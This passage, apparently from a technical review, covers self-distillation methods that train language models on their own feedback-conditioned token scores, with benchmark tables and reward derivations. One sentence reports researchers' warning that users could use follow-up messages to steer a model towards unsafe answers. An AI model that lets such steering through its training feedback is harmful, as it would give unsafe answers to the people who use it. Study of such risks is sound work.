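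Both the feedback and the separate score for each token contributed to the gain. SDPO still beat GRPO when its advantages were averaged over each answer, so that every token got the same advantage. Scoring one token at each position did better, and scoring the 100 most probable tokens at each position did best.

After 60 steps, SDPO reached 39.9 per cent with only the program's output (including any error messages) as feedback, 42.6 per cent with only a correct answer from the group, and 48.3 per cent with both. Much of the gain therefore depends on the pass-or-fail check that GRPO also uses, because that check identifies the correct answer to put in the prompt. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt lowered the score from 48.3 to 44.5 per cent. When the self-teacher wrote new answers from that prompt, 30 per cent of them produced the same test output as the failed attempt, compared with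 10 per cent when the prompt left it out.

SDPO's lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with size. With the older Qwen2.5 family, SDPO did better than GRPO at 7 billion parameters but worse at 1.5 billion. Mixing the two kinds of advantage, with 90 per cent of the weight on GRPO's, helped the smallest Qwen3 model and slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one. All of these models are small, so the trend may not continue up to the size of frontier models.

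### Training on a single hard problem

SDPO can learn from the first error message, before any answer has succeeded. Hübotter and colleagues used SDPO to train Qwen3-8B on one problem at a time until it found a solution. They compared this method with repeated sampling from the unchanged model and with a long conversation that kept the earlier feedback in the prompt. The table shows how often each method found a solution within 2,750 attempts.

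| | SDPO | Repeated sampling | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 hard problems | 78% | 72.3% | 68.4% |
| 9 very hard problems | 53.2% | 41.5% | 35.6% |

On the very hard problems, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as the other two methods to reach a 22 per cent chance of success. It also solved one problem that neither of the others did, first succeeding on attempt 321. The sample is small. The percentages are also higher than they would be for all problems of this difficulty, because the researchers left out problems that no method solved.

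Even with feedback in its prompt, the untrained model solved almost none of these problems, and its accuracy was zero on 78 per cent of them. Training still made progress, so the model's token scores must have been informative. The self-teacher can apparently identify a faulty step before it can write a correct program.

### Learning from the user's next message

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the user's next message as the feedback. They add it to the prompt as "a future user message" that should guide the answer. They trained on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which yielded about 50,000 answers followed by a user reply. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written those answers, so the models being trained learned by rescoring other models' text. The researchers accept that this biases the gradient. The table gives scores before and after training.

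| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

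IFEval checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning. The 8-point gain for Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval 2 is large, but the same model got worse on the mathematics and coding prompts in Arena-Hard. Ordinary fine-tuning on the logged answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so imitating those answers does not explain the gain. Most of the changes for the Olmo models are under a point and could easily be noise.

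WildFeedback contains about 3 per cent of WildChat, selected for conversations in which users complain, correct the model or ask for a revision. Qwen3-8B gained 2.6 points on AlpacaEval when trained on WildFeedback, but 1.4 when trained on a random sample of WildChat of the same size. With the random sample, it also fell slightly below its starting point on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts. The method needs no labels for individual messages, but it benefits from a filter that provides some of the same information.

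Another experiment tested whether a model could adapt to one person. Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked concise, casual summaries for beginners, and it commented on each summary Qwen3-4B wrote. After 50 comments, the trained Qwen3-4B won over 85 per cent of comparisons with its original version, and after 200 it won over 95 per cent. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 comments, the model reversed what it had learned. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, including no emojis and no opening praise, without losing the earlier ones.

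These users were unusually helpful because they were told to comment only on the stated preference. The model that played the user also judged the results by that preference. Real users often change the subject or complain about several things at once. They may also reward bad behaviour, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that someone could use follow-up messages to steer a model towards unsafe answers.

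### Does the score equal the user's hidden reward?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO maximises a reward that the user has in mind but never states. With $o$ for the user's next message, their informal proposition is

$$r(x,y) = \log Z(x,y) + \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, o) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where the difference in brackets is the answer's score and $Z(x,y)$ is a normaliser.

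Their appendix assumes the following:

- The user sends message $o$ with a probability proportional to $p(o \mid x)\exp(r(x,y,o))$, where $r(x,y,o)$ is the reward if the conversation continues with $o$.
- The reward $r(x,y)$ of an answer is the average of $r(x,y,o)$ over the messages the user might send.
- The model follows Bayes' rule when it has the message in its prompt, as the ideal feedback-conditioned model does.

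The proof also requires $p(o \mid x)$ to be the overall frequency of the message across the model's answers. Even then, the equation holds only for the log ratio averaged over the messages that could follow an answer.

The normaliser is a bigger problem. In DPO, $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Here it is

$$Z(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\exp(r(x,y,o))\big]$$

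which depends on the answer and doesn't cancel. If answer A is worth 10 points more than before whatever the user says next, $r(x,y)$ and $\log Z(x,y)$ both rise by 10 and the score stays the same. The score therefore misses exactly the part of an answer's quality that doesn't depend on the reply.

The appendix also gives the average log ratio as the average of $\log\big(p(o \mid x,y)/p(o \mid x)\big)$. This average is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. It measures how much the answer changes what the user is likely to say, for better or worse. Suppose the model writes A and B equally often, and users reply "thanks" to A 73 per cent of the time and "wrong" 27 per cent of the time, with the proportions reversed for B. Both answers have an average score of 0.11.

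The Bayes assumption also conflicts with how SDPO is supposed to work. "Wrong" usually follows B, so under Bayes' rule seeing "wrong" raises the probability of B from 0.50 to 0.73, but SDPO needs the complaint to lower it. It does so in one of the researchers' own examples. When a user asked for an email in a more formal tone, informal words such as "Hey" got strongly negative scores, although people presumably make this request more often after informal drafts. The model evidently treated the message as an instruction for a better answer, whereas under Bayes' rule it would be evidence of which answer came before. The proposition therefore doesn't explain why SDPO works.

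### Demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses an expert's answer in place of feedback. Its method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), shows the model this demonstration $c$ and asks for an answer of its own. The model then writes answers without seeing $c$ and is trained to predict them as it would if it could see $c$. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) distinguishes SDFT, which relies on correct answers, from SDPO, which relies on feedback such as error messages. In practice the two overlap, since SDPO also uses a correct answer when the model has found one.

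Shenfeld and colleagues interpret SDFT as inverse reinforcement learning. They start from the formula behind DPO. If $\pi_{k+1}$ is the best policy for some unknown reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy $\pi_k$, then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log \pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x)\big] + C$$

where $C$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. Nobody knows $\pi_{k+1}$, so they assume that the model with the demonstration in its prompt is a good approximation. Dropping $\beta$ and $C$ gives

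$$r(x,y,c) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x)$$

The policy gradient for this reward matches the gradient of the KL loss. But as with DPO, any teacher is the best policy for a reward defined from its own log ratio, even one that generalizes wrongly from the demonstration. So the argument depends on whether the teacher is good.

A test of this used requests that each require a particular software tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose correctly 42 per cent of the time by itself and 100 per cent of the time with a demonstration for the same request. Copying could explain the perfect score, but all 50 of the model's explanations that were checked contained valid reasoning. The best policy should also stay close to the current one. The teacher, which is the model given the demonstration, had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the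 demonstrations. This doesn't show that the teacher is close to the best policy, which is unknown.

After SDFT training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89 per cent of test questions with every detail correct, compared with 80 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that used the facts indirectly, the scores were 98 and 80. As with SDPO, larger models benefited more. On science questions, SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but led by 4 points at 7 billion and by 7 points at 14 billion. SDFT took about four times as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning.

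These experiments used the KL divergence in the other direction, from teacher to policy, because it worked better. Their results are stronger evidence for the training method than for the reward interpretation, which requires the original direction.

### Teachers with different weights

On-policy distillation usually takes its target from another model. The policy writes the answers, and the teacher, often a larger model, supplies the token probabilities. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that this too amounts to maximising an implicit reward. Adding and subtracting $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ inside the loss gives

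$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. Minimising the left side is the same as maximising the log ratio of teacher to reference with a KL penalty of strength 1.

The reference model cancels, so it can be any model that gives every token some probability, as *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) also notes. It can even be left out. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does this by taking the teacher's plain log-probability as the reward and adding a bonus for randomness, and Hübotter and colleagues describe SDPO in the same way. So the same training run is consistent with many different rewards, and nothing in the loss favors one over another.

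The choice of reference does matter if developers change the weight of the reward. Yang and colleagues multiply it by $\lambda$, which changes the target to

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_T(y \mid x)^{\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}$$

If one of two possible answers has a probability of 0.2 under the reference and 0.6 under the teacher, a $\lambda$ of 1.25 sets the target at 0.70, above the teacher's probability. The teacher in the experiment was Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and it averaged 46.0 per cent on four competition benchmarks. Distilling it into the original model gave 46.5 per cent with a $\lambda$ of 1 and 48.0 per cent with a $\lambda$ of 1.25. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's average only to 46.9 per cent.

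With a $\lambda$ of 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Yang and colleagues suspect that the policy was exploiting tokens with extreme log ratios, and *REOPD* (2026) warns of the same problem when one multiplier is used for every token. So the scale of an implicit reward affects the result when there is a KL penalty, even though the derivation of SDFT drops $\beta$ as irrelevant.

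*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a log ratio from a weak model to train a stronger one. After reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 51.3 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A 7-billion-parameter model started at 56.7 per cent, and training it to imitate the smaller model lowered its score to about 50. The researchers instead rewarded the larger model on each token, using the log ratio of the small model's probabilities after and before reinforcement learning, and its score rose to 63.1 per cent. The ratio removes much of what the small model was already bad at and keeps what its training changed.

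Feng and colleagues take the reward from the log ratio of two already trained models, whereas DPO fits a log ratio to preferences. They can't tell how large the reward should be, because its scale depends on the KL penalty used to train the small model, so they adjust the strength of the larger model's penalty during training.

### Different weights or a different prompt

DPO and SDPO both score an answer with the log ratio of two language-model distributions, but they use the ratio in nearly opposite ways.

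| | DPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score | $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ | $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, f)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$ |
| Shared by both distributions | The prompt | The weights |
| Different | The weights | The prompt |
| Feedback needed | Two answers and a preference | One answer and any text |
| Score before training | Zero for every answer | Already depends on the feedback |
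| Part that training adjusts | The top of the ratio | The bottom of the ratio |
| Score as training succeeds | Preferred and rejected answers move apart | Moves towards zero |

In DPO, the model learns the score during training and can then score new answers without feedback. SDPO takes its score from the model's existing ability to use feedback, and needs fresh feedback for each new answer. It trains the policy until the feedback makes no further difference, so a score near zero can mean either that the policy has already learned what the feedback teaches or that the model was never able to use it.

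The formula for the best policy applies less directly to SDPO than to SDFT. In SDFT, the demonstration is tied to the question, so every answer to that question has the same teacher. In SDPO, the self-teacher's prompt contains feedback on a particular answer, so different answers can have different self-teachers. For example, the feedback on "YES, water is wet." is a complaint, while a plain "YES" might receive thanks. As a result, no single distribution is the target for all answers, and scores computed with different feedback aren't on a common scale.

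In practice, the policy and the self-teacher also share weights only approximately, because SDPO needed a frozen or slowly updated self-teacher for stable training. The two distributions then differ in weights as well as prompt, so part of the log ratio measures how far the policy has moved from the self-teacher during training.

In DPO, the loss rises whenever the implicit reward ranks a pair differently from its preference label. SDPO has no such label to check its token scores against, so if the model misreads the feedback, training pushes the policy towards the misreading.

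## What feedback-conditioned scores measure and where they mislead

SDPO rewards a token when feedback in the prompt makes it more probable, whatever the reason. In *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived an exact identity for what this score measures if a model treats feedback consistently. Taken literally, the identity implies that when the feedback is a complaint about an answer, SDPO can reward that answer.

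### How each token changes the expected feedback

Shen and colleagues assume that the model's predictions with and without feedback both come from one joint distribution $P(y, f \mid x)$ over answers and feedback. The probability that a given token comes next and the feedback is $f$ can then be written in two ways:

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})\,P(f \mid x, y_{<t}) = P(f \mid x, y_{\le t})\,\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

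Rearranging and taking logarithms gives the token's score:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \log P(f \mid x, y_{\le t}) - \log P(f \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The score is therefore the change in the log-probability of the feedback when the token is added. Over a whole answer, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \log\frac{P(f \mid x, y)}{P(f \mid x)}$$

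The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information between the answer and the feedback, which is positive if this answer makes the feedback more likely than usual. For whole answers, the equation is the Bayes identity behind hindsight relabelling. Shen and colleagues also divide it into tokens.

Suppose a model answers the question whether water is wet with "YES" 40 per cent of the time, "YES, water is wet." 40 per cent of the time and "Well, it depends." 20 per cent of the time. Users who wanted one word never complain about the first answer, complain about the second 60 per cent of the time and about the third 80 per cent of the time. Before the model writes anything, the chance of a complaint is 0.40. These are the scores for the second answer when the feedback is a complaint:

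| Token | Chance of a complaint before | Chance after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.288 |
| , | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.693 |
| water is wet. | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Whole answer | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.405 |

If the feedback is a report that all tests passed, a token's score is the change in the log-probability of success, which is a sensible process reward that needs no step labels. But if the feedback is a complaint, as in the table, the comma gets the highest score because it makes the complaint more likely. Training on these scores would teach the model to write the comma more often.

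### Evidence or instruction

SDPO works only if the complaint lowers the comma's probability. Shen and colleagues don't discuss this conflict, so the following argument is an analysis of their assumption and the published prompts, not one of their results.

SDPO places the model's original answer after the feedback, where the next draft would go, and measures how probable it is there. A complaint makes that answer more likely if the model interprets the complaint as evidence of what it wrote, and less likely if it interprets the complaint as an instruction for the next draft.

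In one example from the tool-use prompts of Shen and colleagues, a user asks for a random picture of an axolotl, and the model calls a search function instead of the function that returns a random image. The feedback names both the call the model made and the expected one. It is therefore conclusive evidence that the old answer contained the search call, even though, as an instruction, it rules that call out.

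The wording around the feedback favours one reading or the other:

| Method | How the prompt presents the feedback | Reading it invites |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO on programs | A "previous assessment" with failed tests, then a request to solve the problem | Instruction |
| SDPO on multiple-choice questions | The correct answer, then a request to solve the problem | Instruction, though both readings favour the correct answer |
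| Kara and Ersoy | Expert feedback on "a prior attempt", then a request for a fresh solution | Instruction |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | A "future user message" that should guide the answer | Both |
| Feedback-conditional policy | A comment before the problem, with training on the answer that received it | Evidence |

Words such as "previous" and "prior" separate the criticised answer from the one the model has to write. A "future" message is a reaction to the answer being written, so the prompt of Kleine Buening and colleagues needs an added instruction to use the message as guidance. The feedback-conditional policy deliberately treats feedback as evidence about the answer being written, and its developers supply praise to get good answers.

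Under the instruction reading, the joint-distribution assumption may not hold. If a joint distribution exists, the model's prediction without feedback must be an average of its predictions with each possible message, weighted by how likely the message is. Suppose the comma has a probability of 0.50 without feedback, 0.08 with a complaint and 0.45 with thanks. A weighted average of 0.08 and 0.45 can't exceed 0.45, so if complaints and thanks are the only possible messages, no joint distribution fits these three predictions.

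A third message, such as a request for an explanation, might raise the comma's probability to 0.95 and make a suitable average possible. The joint distribution would then exist, but it wouldn't describe real users. It would make the complaint "I said YES or NO only" less likely after the comma than before it. $P(f \mid x, y)$ would measure how well the answer obeys the message, as if the user had sent the message first, rather than predict what users will say. That may still be a useful reward, and the pointwise mutual information still equals the sum of the scores.

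Shen and colleagues tested one consequence of their assumption. For 100 multiple-choice questions on materials science, they told each model that the correct answer was A, then B, then C, then D, and made it give a letter immediately each time. The model's prediction without a hint was a weighted average of the four predictions with hints, to within 0.001, for every question with Qwen3-8B and for 80 per cent with Olmo3-7B.

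This is weak support, because both models usually followed the hints almost completely. Averages of four near-certain predictions can reproduce almost any distribution over four letters, so a model that follows the hints will pass the test regardless of what it predicts without them. The hints also stated an answer rather than criticising one. Shen and colleagues describe the test as checking a necessary consequence of the assumption at a single position, and say it doesn't establish the assumption for whole answers.

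### Which feedback gives the clearest scores

Kara and Ersoy found that copying can also give scores the wrong sign. When a critique quoted a student model's faulty step word for word and then corrected it, the self-teacher gave the faulty tokens mostly positive scores. They suspect induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. These heads would make the quoted mistake more likely, and the correction after it would not prevent this. Copying would also explain why SDPO did worse on programming when the prompt included the failed attempt.

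Without the student's work, the self-teacher tended to assign higher probability to other wordings when the critique only confirmed that a step was correct, so the correct tokens got negative scores. Using a reference solution gave nearly every token a negative score, even when the student's answer was entirely right, because the reference used different notation or another line of argument.

The critiques that worked best repeated the correct steps, replaced the first wrong step and continued from there in the student's style. For the earlier problem about a £40 shirt with 25 per cent off and a £5 voucher, the critique would keep the first step, "25 per cent of 40 is 10", replace "40 + 10 = 50" with "40 − 10 = 30", and finish with "30 − 5 = 25". It would then contain the correct step for the self-teacher to copy, but not the wrong one.

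Kara and Ersoy compared this step-aligned critique with reference solutions and with GRPO on competition mathematics. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the much larger QwQ-32B wrote the critiques. The table gives the results for 12 answers to each of 30 test problems.

| Training signal | Average accuracy | Problems solved by majority vote | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, GRPO | 19.72% | 8 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
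| Reference solution | 30.56% | 13 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Step-aligned critique | 35.83% | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

The critique's average accuracy was 16.11 points higher than GRPO's and 5.27 points higher than the reference solution's. The 5.27-point lead amounts to 19 more correct answers out of 360, and the researchers picked the best checkpoint for each measure on the same 30 problems. They also chose training problems that the model solved less than a third of the time, because earlier work suggested that self-distillation has its greatest advantage on hard problems.

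QwQ-32B had the reference solution when it wrote its critiques, and for a wrong answer it had to supply a full corrected solution with the final result. The comparison is therefore between two complete solutions, one of which follows the student's steps, so it doesn't show that comments are better than solutions. When a student ran out of tokens without making progress, the critic replaced most of the work, and the scores looked much like those from a reference solution.

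### Credit for generic phrases

A token can get a high score without helping to solve the problem. In a program that Shen and colleagues show for a problem about binary strings, "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. Such tokens may predict success on almost any programming problem.

Their correction, CREDIT, swaps in a different question $x'$ from the same training batch while keeping the answer and feedback. It then subtracts part of the token's log-probability under that mismatched prompt:

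$$R_t = \log\frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - \lambda \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x', f, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the self-teacher. With the KL loss, the target for each possible next token $v$ becomes proportional to

$$\frac{\pi_T(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(v \mid x', f, y_{<t})^{\lambda}}$$

Suppose the self-teacher gives a generic token a probability of 0.6 and a problem-specific token 0.4. With the other question in the prompt, these probabilities become 0.6 and 0.01. Shen and colleagues use a $\lambda$ of 0.1, which makes the target for each token about 0.50.

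The formula favours any token that would be unlikely after another question, so it could also favour irrelevant tokens. The researchers compute the loss over only the self-teacher's 20 most probable tokens for programs and 100 for other tasks, which should limit this problem. A full correction would subtract the whole log ratio under the other question, but CREDIT leaves out the term computed without feedback to save computation.

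Averaged over four science subjects and tool use, Qwen3-8B scored 67.0 per cent with CREDIT and 66.0 with SDPO, while Olmo3-7B scored 68.2 with CREDIT and 63.8 with SDPO. More than half of Olmo's gain came from biology, where its accuracy rose from 42.0 to 54.1 per cent, and its average gain on the other four tasks was about 2.5 points. The biology scores are uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals that extend more than 11 points either way. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B rose from 48.1 to 49.8 per cent.

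The gains are small, but the correction added only about 1 per cent to the training time. The correction works only when it is weak. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the question-specific part of the signal shrank from about 0.18 to 0.07 during training, and accuracy fell. Shen and colleagues think a correction that is too strong makes the policy more generic, which leaves even less question-specific signal for the next update.

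### Training the self-teacher on right and wrong answers

CREDIT changes the scores but still relies on the model's existing ability to use feedback. In SDPO, the self-teacher's weights slowly follow the policy's, but the loss does not train the self-teacher to use feedback better. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, argue that this limits learning. On programming problems, they found that the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect answers shrank during SDPO training.

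Their method, Variational Policy Distillation (VPD), trains the self-teacher as well. After the policy has written its answers and a checker has marked them right or wrong, VPD alternates between two steps:

1. In the teacher step, the prompt includes the feedback on each answer. Training raises the probability of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones, relative to the current policy without feedback.
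2. In the student step, the policy trains on the same answers without feedback, using SDPO's KL loss to move towards the improved self-teacher.

One network acts as both teacher and student, with one teacher step for every five student steps. The method is a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between improving an approximation to an unknown distribution and fitting a model to that approximation. Here the unknown distribution is the best policy for the pass-or-fail reward under a KL penalty.

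For the teacher step, Li and colleagues rearrange the formula for the best policy, as in DPO, and get the implicit reward

$$\tilde r(x,y,f) = \beta \log \frac{q(y \mid x, f)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

where $q$ is the self-teacher. At the start of a teacher step, only the prompts differ between the two distributions. Their weights then differ too, because the policy's probabilities stay frozen while the self-teacher trains.

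The DPO loss needs two answers to one prompt, but here each answer's prompt contains its own feedback. The researchers instead use binary classifier optimisation, which treats right and wrong answers separately:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\tilde r(y^+) - \delta\big) - \log\sigma\big(\delta - \tilde r(y^-)\big)$$

The threshold $\delta$ is halfway between the average rewards of the right and wrong answers. Suppose a right answer has a log ratio of 2 and a wrong one has 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, their rewards are 0.2 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.15, and each term of the loss is 0.668. If training lowers the wrong answer's log ratio to −4, its reward is −0.4, the threshold moves to −0.1, and each term falls to 0.554.

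Without paired responses, the normalising term $\beta \log Z(x)$ no longer cancels. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and $\beta = 0.1$, this term is 0.99 for a problem the reference policy solves 90 per cent of the time and 0.54 for one it solves 1 per cent of the time. A single threshold can't match both values, but it can still separate right answers from wrong ones, because at the optimum the right answers to these two problems have implicit rewards of 0.01 and 0.46, and the wrong ones −0.99 and −0.54.

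The teacher step also resolves the conflict between evidence and instruction, although Li and colleagues don't present it this way. It trains the model to assign a failed program lower probability when the prompt includes that program's error report. But if error reports accompany only failed programs, the self-teacher could learn the shortcut of lowering every token's probability whenever it is given a report, without locating the mistake. The gap between right and wrong answers grew during VPD training, but either this shortcut or better use of the report could have caused that.

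The table gives accuracy on LiveCodeBench and average accuracy on questions from four sciences. For the science questions, the feedback was a correct answer from the same group.

| Task and starting model | GRPO | SDPO | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, Qwen3-8B | 45.6% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| Science, Qwen3-1.7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 74.3% |
| Science, Qwen3-8B | 73.1% | 74.4% | 77.2% |
| Science, Olmo3-7B | 65.7% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
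| Science, Qwen3-4B-Base | 74.5% | Collapsed | 64.0% |

The first four rows show consistent gains, although SDPO still did better on materials science with Qwen3-8B. Combining SDPO's scores with GRPO's rewards in a single update didn't match VPD's average in any of those settings. The gains seem to depend on how often the teacher step runs. With Qwen3-1.7B, running a teacher step after every student step lowered the science average from 74.3 to 70.2 per cent, and running one after every ten lowered it to 69.3, about the same as GRPO. VPD also took 30 to 55 per cent longer to run than SDPO.

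VPD can use critiques that the model writes itself. Qwen3-8B received its failed answer and the letter of the correct option, and had to explain the mistake in two or three sentences. With this feedback, VPD averaged 78.1 per cent and SDPO 74.9 per cent. The model didn't have to detect its error or find the right option, so these scores aren't evidence that self-critique would work without an answer key.

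### Training agents to predict what happens next

Agents act through tools, so the only feedback they get is often the result of an action, such as a customer's record or an error from an app. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* that a self-teacher gains little from such results. They tested agents on customer service tasks for a shop and counted a task as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded.

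| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 35.7% |
| SDPO with observed results | 30.4% | 36.8% |
| SDPO with correct outcomes and success labels added | 22.5% | 30.6% |
| GRPO with task rewards | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| SELF with observed results | 38.7% | 43.2% |

More informative feedback made SDPO perform worse than no training. Guo and colleagues don't establish why, but the result shows that adding true, relevant information to the prompt can harm the policy.

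The paper's own method, SELF, uses no task rewards and adds a second loss for predicting what the environment will return after each action. An ablation with the smaller model removed this loss and gave the self-teacher the feedback at test time too. The self-teacher solved 30.1 per cent of the tasks and its student 29.4, so the self-teacher had almost no advantage to pass on. With the prediction loss at its default weight, the self-teacher solved 46.7 per cent and the student 38.7.

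Song and colleagues had already found that predicting critiques helped when they combined it with reinforcement learning. SELF's ablation shows that prediction can also improve the self-teacher. But the best self-teacher didn't produce the best student. A smaller weight on prediction raised the self-teacher's success rate to 49.1 per cent, but its student's success rate was 36.5 per cent. Training only to predict the environment lowered the agent's success rate to 20.1 per cent, well below its starting point.

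SELF trains the model's estimate of the feedback given the action, while self-distillation uses its estimate of the action given the feedback. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that the two estimates are consistent with a single joint distribution. Training both might make them more consistent, but Guo and colleagues measured task success and prediction accuracy, not consistency.

SDPO also reduced the smaller model's general ability somewhat. Its MMLU-Pro score fell from 34.4 to 31.0 after training with SDPO, but was 34.5 with SELF. SDPO lowered scores on general knowledge and instruction following by 1 to 2 points, while SELF preserved them.

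### When outcome rewards work better

The last row of the VPD table shows a cold start, in which training begins from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no instruction training. SDPO drove its accuracy to zero within a few steps. VPD delayed the decline and ended well above the model's initial 41.1 per cent, but GRPO scored 10.5 points higher. Li and colleagues suspect that a base model can't use the feedback in its prompt well enough to provide a good target. GRPO doesn't need that ability because it only requires some correct answers to reinforce.

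The other failure was in mathematics, where Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition problems. SDPO collapsed and VPD collapsed later, while GRPO reached 83.8 per cent on MATH-500. Li and colleagues suggest that following the self-teacher token by token restricts the search for a valid derivation and can reinforce flawed steps. They cite *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) as finding the same weakness in mathematics.

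The feedback in these runs was another correct solution, and Kara and Ersoy found that this kind of feedback penalises correct steps that are worded differently. This may have contributed to the collapse but can't fully explain it, because the same kind of feedback helped on science questions. Training with reference solutions as feedback also beat GRPO in Kara and Ersoy's own mathematics experiment, which used a frozen teacher, selected hard problems and stopped after about 70 updates. The evidence therefore suggests that long training on another solution's token probabilities is risky, but not that self-distillation always fails in mathematics.

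What the self-teacher's prompt contains can also cause accuracy to collapse on programming tasks. Shen and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason before answering, then gave the self-teacher that reasoning without a solution. With CREDIT, accuracy rose to 57.1 per cent by step 35 and then fell to 26.7 per cent. Training was much more stable when the prompt contained a solution and no reasoning. Shen and colleagues suspect that without a solution, the self-teacher increasingly amplified its own errors.

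*H²SD* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods with the same hints on logic puzzles and mathematics. A stronger model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote each hint, which contained key steps and a verified answer. Direct distillation from a self-teacher with the hint in its prompt raised Qwen3-14B's average on Sudoku from 6.0 to 17.8 per cent, but lowered its average on Calcudoku, a similar puzzle with arithmetic rules, from 15.7 to 0.8 per cent. On mathematics, it helped both models tested, but less than GRPO did.

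Cai and colleagues therefore treat successes and failures differently. After a failure, their method trains the policy towards a frozen self-teacher that has the hint in its prompt. After a success, the self-teacher's prompt contains the policy's own correct answer and a request to rephrase it. Its scores then change only the size of the update:

$$\hat A_t = A\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\big(e^{\mathrm{sign}(A)\Delta_t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon\big)\big]$$

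Here $A$ is GRPO's advantage for the whole answer and $\Delta_t$ is the token's log ratio. Suppose $A$ is 0.75, $\lambda$ is 0.5, $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a correct token has a $\Delta_t$ of −2.36. Direct distillation would lower this token's probability. The exponential is 0.09, which the clip raises to 0.8, so the token's advantage is 0.675 and its probability still goes up.

Across the puzzles and mathematics, this hybrid averaged 50.1 per cent with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 36.6 for GRPO, and 36.5 per cent with Qwen3-14B, compared with 27.2. GRPO didn't have the hints, but three other methods did and none of them beat GRPO's overall average with either model, so how a method uses a correct hint can matter as much as having one.

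### When the user is wrong or dishonest

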